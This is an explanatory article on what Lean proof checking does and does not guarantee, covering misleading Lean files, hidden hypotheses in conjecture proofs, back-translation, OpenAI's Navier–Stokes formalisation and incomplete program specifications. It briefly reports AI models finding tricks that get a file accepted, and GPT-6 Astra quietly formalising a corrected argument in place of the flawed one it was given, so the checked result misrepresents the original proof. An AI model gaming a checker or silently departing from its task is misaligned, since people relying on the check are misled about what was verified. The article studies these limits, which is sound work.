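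A Lean file can contain malicious code because it can change the notation and run its own programs. Lean's reference manual calls code malicious if it goes out of its way to mislead the user or exploit bugs, and it includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this category. This is a sensible precaution even when there is no intent to deceive, because a model that keeps revising a file until Lean accepts it may come across a trick before it finds a proof. A reader can also be misled by accident. Dillies (2025) described a past bug that could make Lean silently fail to record a theorem, so someone reading Lean's output would not notice that the proof was wrong.

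Altered definitions can make an easy theorem look like a hard one. If a file defines "prime" to mean "odd", it is trivial to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, which is a famous unsolved problem under the usual definition. Rute recommended the tool SafeVerify, which compares the finished proof with a separate file containing the intended statement and definitions. This stops the proof's author from changing the statement, but someone still has to get the reference file right.

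Lean's conventions can also hide a mistake in the original text. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of the smallest natural number *n* for which *x* + *y* = *n* has no solution in natural numbers. There is no such *n*, because *x* = *n* and *y* = 0 is always a solution. But Lean's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses this function therefore gives *n* the value 0, and Lean will accept theorems about *n* even though no number fits the original definition.

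### What the conjecture proofs assume

A machine-checked proof can depend heavily on its hypotheses, as the study of 100 open conjectures shows. Khaitan and colleagues produced Lean proofs for the nine conjectures the model had solved and for four other problems, about 13,000 lines in all. None of the files contains `sorry` or an added axiom, but Mathlib lacks much of the geometry that the conjectures concern, so the researchers entered the missing facts as named hypotheses.

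The proofs of two conjectures about magnetic fields on curved spaces use a compactness theorem that Mathlib does not contain. They take this theorem as a hypothesis, and Lean checks the argument that follows from it. A paper does much the same when it cites a known result, and in both cases the reader has to check that the result is stated correctly. The command `#print axioms` does not show this assumption, because it lists axioms and not hypotheses.

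The abstract mentions assumed geometric facts for "a couple of questions", but the appendix describes such assumptions for eight of the nine solved conjectures. The ninth proof builds some standard formulas into its definitions. Lean has therefore verified less of each solution than the phrase "formalized in Lean" suggests. The solutions may still be correct, since many of the assumed facts are well established.

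By contrast, the two answers that exploited missing conditions needed no geometric hypotheses. One of the problems was whether a generalised surface that touches a smooth one closely enough at a point must lie inside the smooth one near that point. The model's counterexample was a plane with infinitely many parallel planes stacked ever closer to it, each with a rapidly shrinking weight. The original problem allowed only whole-number weights, but the researchers' version omitted this condition, so Lean fully verified an answer to a problem they had not meant to pose.

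Khaitan and colleagues checked the formal statements by *back-translation*. One model translated each Lean statement literally into English, and another compared the result with the source. This caught two faulty drafts. One omitted a change of scale between two sets of coordinates, which would have left a hypothesis without real content, and the other omitted the part of the conclusion about weights that are not whole numbers. After corrections, all thirteen files passed. These included the two for defective problems, because comparing a statement with its source can't reveal that the source is missing a condition.

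The paper does not report how often back-translation misses an error, and one large project gives reason for caution. According to Bastounis and colleagues, Meta claimed in spring 2026 to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, using mainly AI to check that the meaning was preserved. Meta reported formalising 56% of the target statements in one book, but a Lean user who examined that book could not find a single one without a fatal error. This was a forum comment, not a systematic audit, but other experienced users also disputed the project's claims.

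### The Navier–Stokes proof

Even when the final theorem is right, the formal proof may not support the written one. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. It published a Lean proof and, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), a 166-page paper.

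Bastounis and colleagues found two places where the paper and the Lean proof differ. One is a bound on the function $N^{-1}F$, which the proof obtains from another function *F* by solving a differential equation. If $\|F\|_m$ measures the size of *F* and its derivatives up to order *m*, the two versions are:

$$\text{paper: } \|N^{-1}F\|_m \le C_m\,\|F\|_{m+4} \qquad\qquad \text{Lean: } \|N^{-1}F\|_m \le K_m\,\|F\|_{m+5}$$

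The Lean version is weaker because it requires control of one more derivative of *F*. The Lean proof also differs in a bound involving pressure, where it reaches a different inequality by a different argument.

A model's Lean proof can differ from the written argument it was asked to formalise, probably because the model stops once Lean accepts the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrated this by giving GPT-6 Astra a false proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. It factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the expression equals 1. Asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and produced a valid proof. A student who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might conclude that the original proof was right.

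The study does not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, and the theorem that Lean checked holds despite the differences. The weaker bound was evidently strong enough for the rest of the formal argument. Hansen thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution, according to Hindustan Times, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The finding matters to anyone relying on the paper, because its 166 pages could contain a mistake even if the Lean proof is valid.

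Two examples cannot show how common such differences are. Finding them also takes a lot of work. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that the discovery took two weeks of detailed checking and that OpenAI has confirmed the discrepancy.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is harder than the halting problem, which is deciding whether any given program will stop and which no program can solve in general. Their theorem concerns a translator that must always recognise whether the objects in a text exist. It rules out a perfect translator for all texts, but it does not show that any particular lemma is hard to translate or that an expert can't compare two versions of it.

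Lean cannot settle whether OpenAI solved the problem that mathematicians cared about. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems eligible for the million-dollar prize only through a "controversial loophole".

### Programs that meet an incomplete specification

Programmers can formally prove that code meets a *specification*, a precise description of what it should do. Unlike tests, such a proof covers every possible input. But the specification can leave out something the user wanted, just as a formal theorem can leave out a condition.

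The earlier function for the largest sum of consecutive numbers wrongly returns 0 when every number in the list is negative. A programmer might specify only that its result must be at least as large as the sum of every run of consecutive numbers. The function meets this specification for every list, and Lean could verify a proof that it does. The specification should also have required the result to equal the sum of one of the runs.

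Adding that requirement exposes the error, but only if the specification also excludes empty runs, whose sum is 0. Neither version limits the program's running time or memory use.

A model can write the code, the specification and the proof, and misunderstand the request in all three. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* therefore advises programmers to learn to read the theorems that describe their software, even if Claude writes the Lean code. A programmer can also test a specification by looking for a useless program that satisfies it. In this example, a function that always returned an enormous number would meet the first specification for most ordinary lists, which strongly suggests that the specification is missing something.

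### What formal checking costs and saves

Formalising a proof used to take a lot of expert time. According to Plus' *proof assistants part 2*, after four mathematicians proved the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture in a 33-page paper in 2023, about thirty people worked on formalising it in Lean. AI has made this much faster. OpenAI reports that its agents reached their Navier–Stokes solution in about 88 hours and that GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and verify it. According to *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization* (2026), a second-hand account, Tao said in June 2026 that AI was completing almost all the formalisation tasks in one number theory project within hours. Similar tasks had taken skilled volunteers weeks.

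Choosing the right definitions can still be slow. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes individual proofs as less frustrating than discovering that an earlier decision had blocked progress, which in one case meant rewriting several definitions and proofs.

*Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that a reader of a formally checked proof needs to understand only its statement, definitions and assumptions. How much work this takes depends on the subject. Anyone who knows school algebra can check the statement about *a* + 1/*a*, but checking the hypotheses in the conjecture study requires a specialist in geometric analysis. Formalising a proof can also help correct the written version. Khaitan and colleagues found a sign error in one of their formulas this way.

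Some results hardly need Lean at all. One conjecture in the study implied that a certain weighted surface area is below 2 for every convex body in any number of dimensions. The model's counterexample was a nine-dimensional cube with sides of length 4.8, for which the area is

$$18\,e^{-1.44}\,\operatorname{erf}(1.2)^8 \approx 2.01$$

Here erf is a standard function in most scientific software. A mathematician can derive the formula in a few lines and evaluate it in seconds.

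A formal proof also does little to explain why a result is true. Mathematicians interviewed by NPR believed the Navier–Stokes proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it. Someone who needs only the final theorem can rely on the Lean proof after checking its statement, definitions and assumptions. But a mathematician who wants to use the paper's stronger bound in new work has to check the written argument, because Lean has verified only the weaker one.
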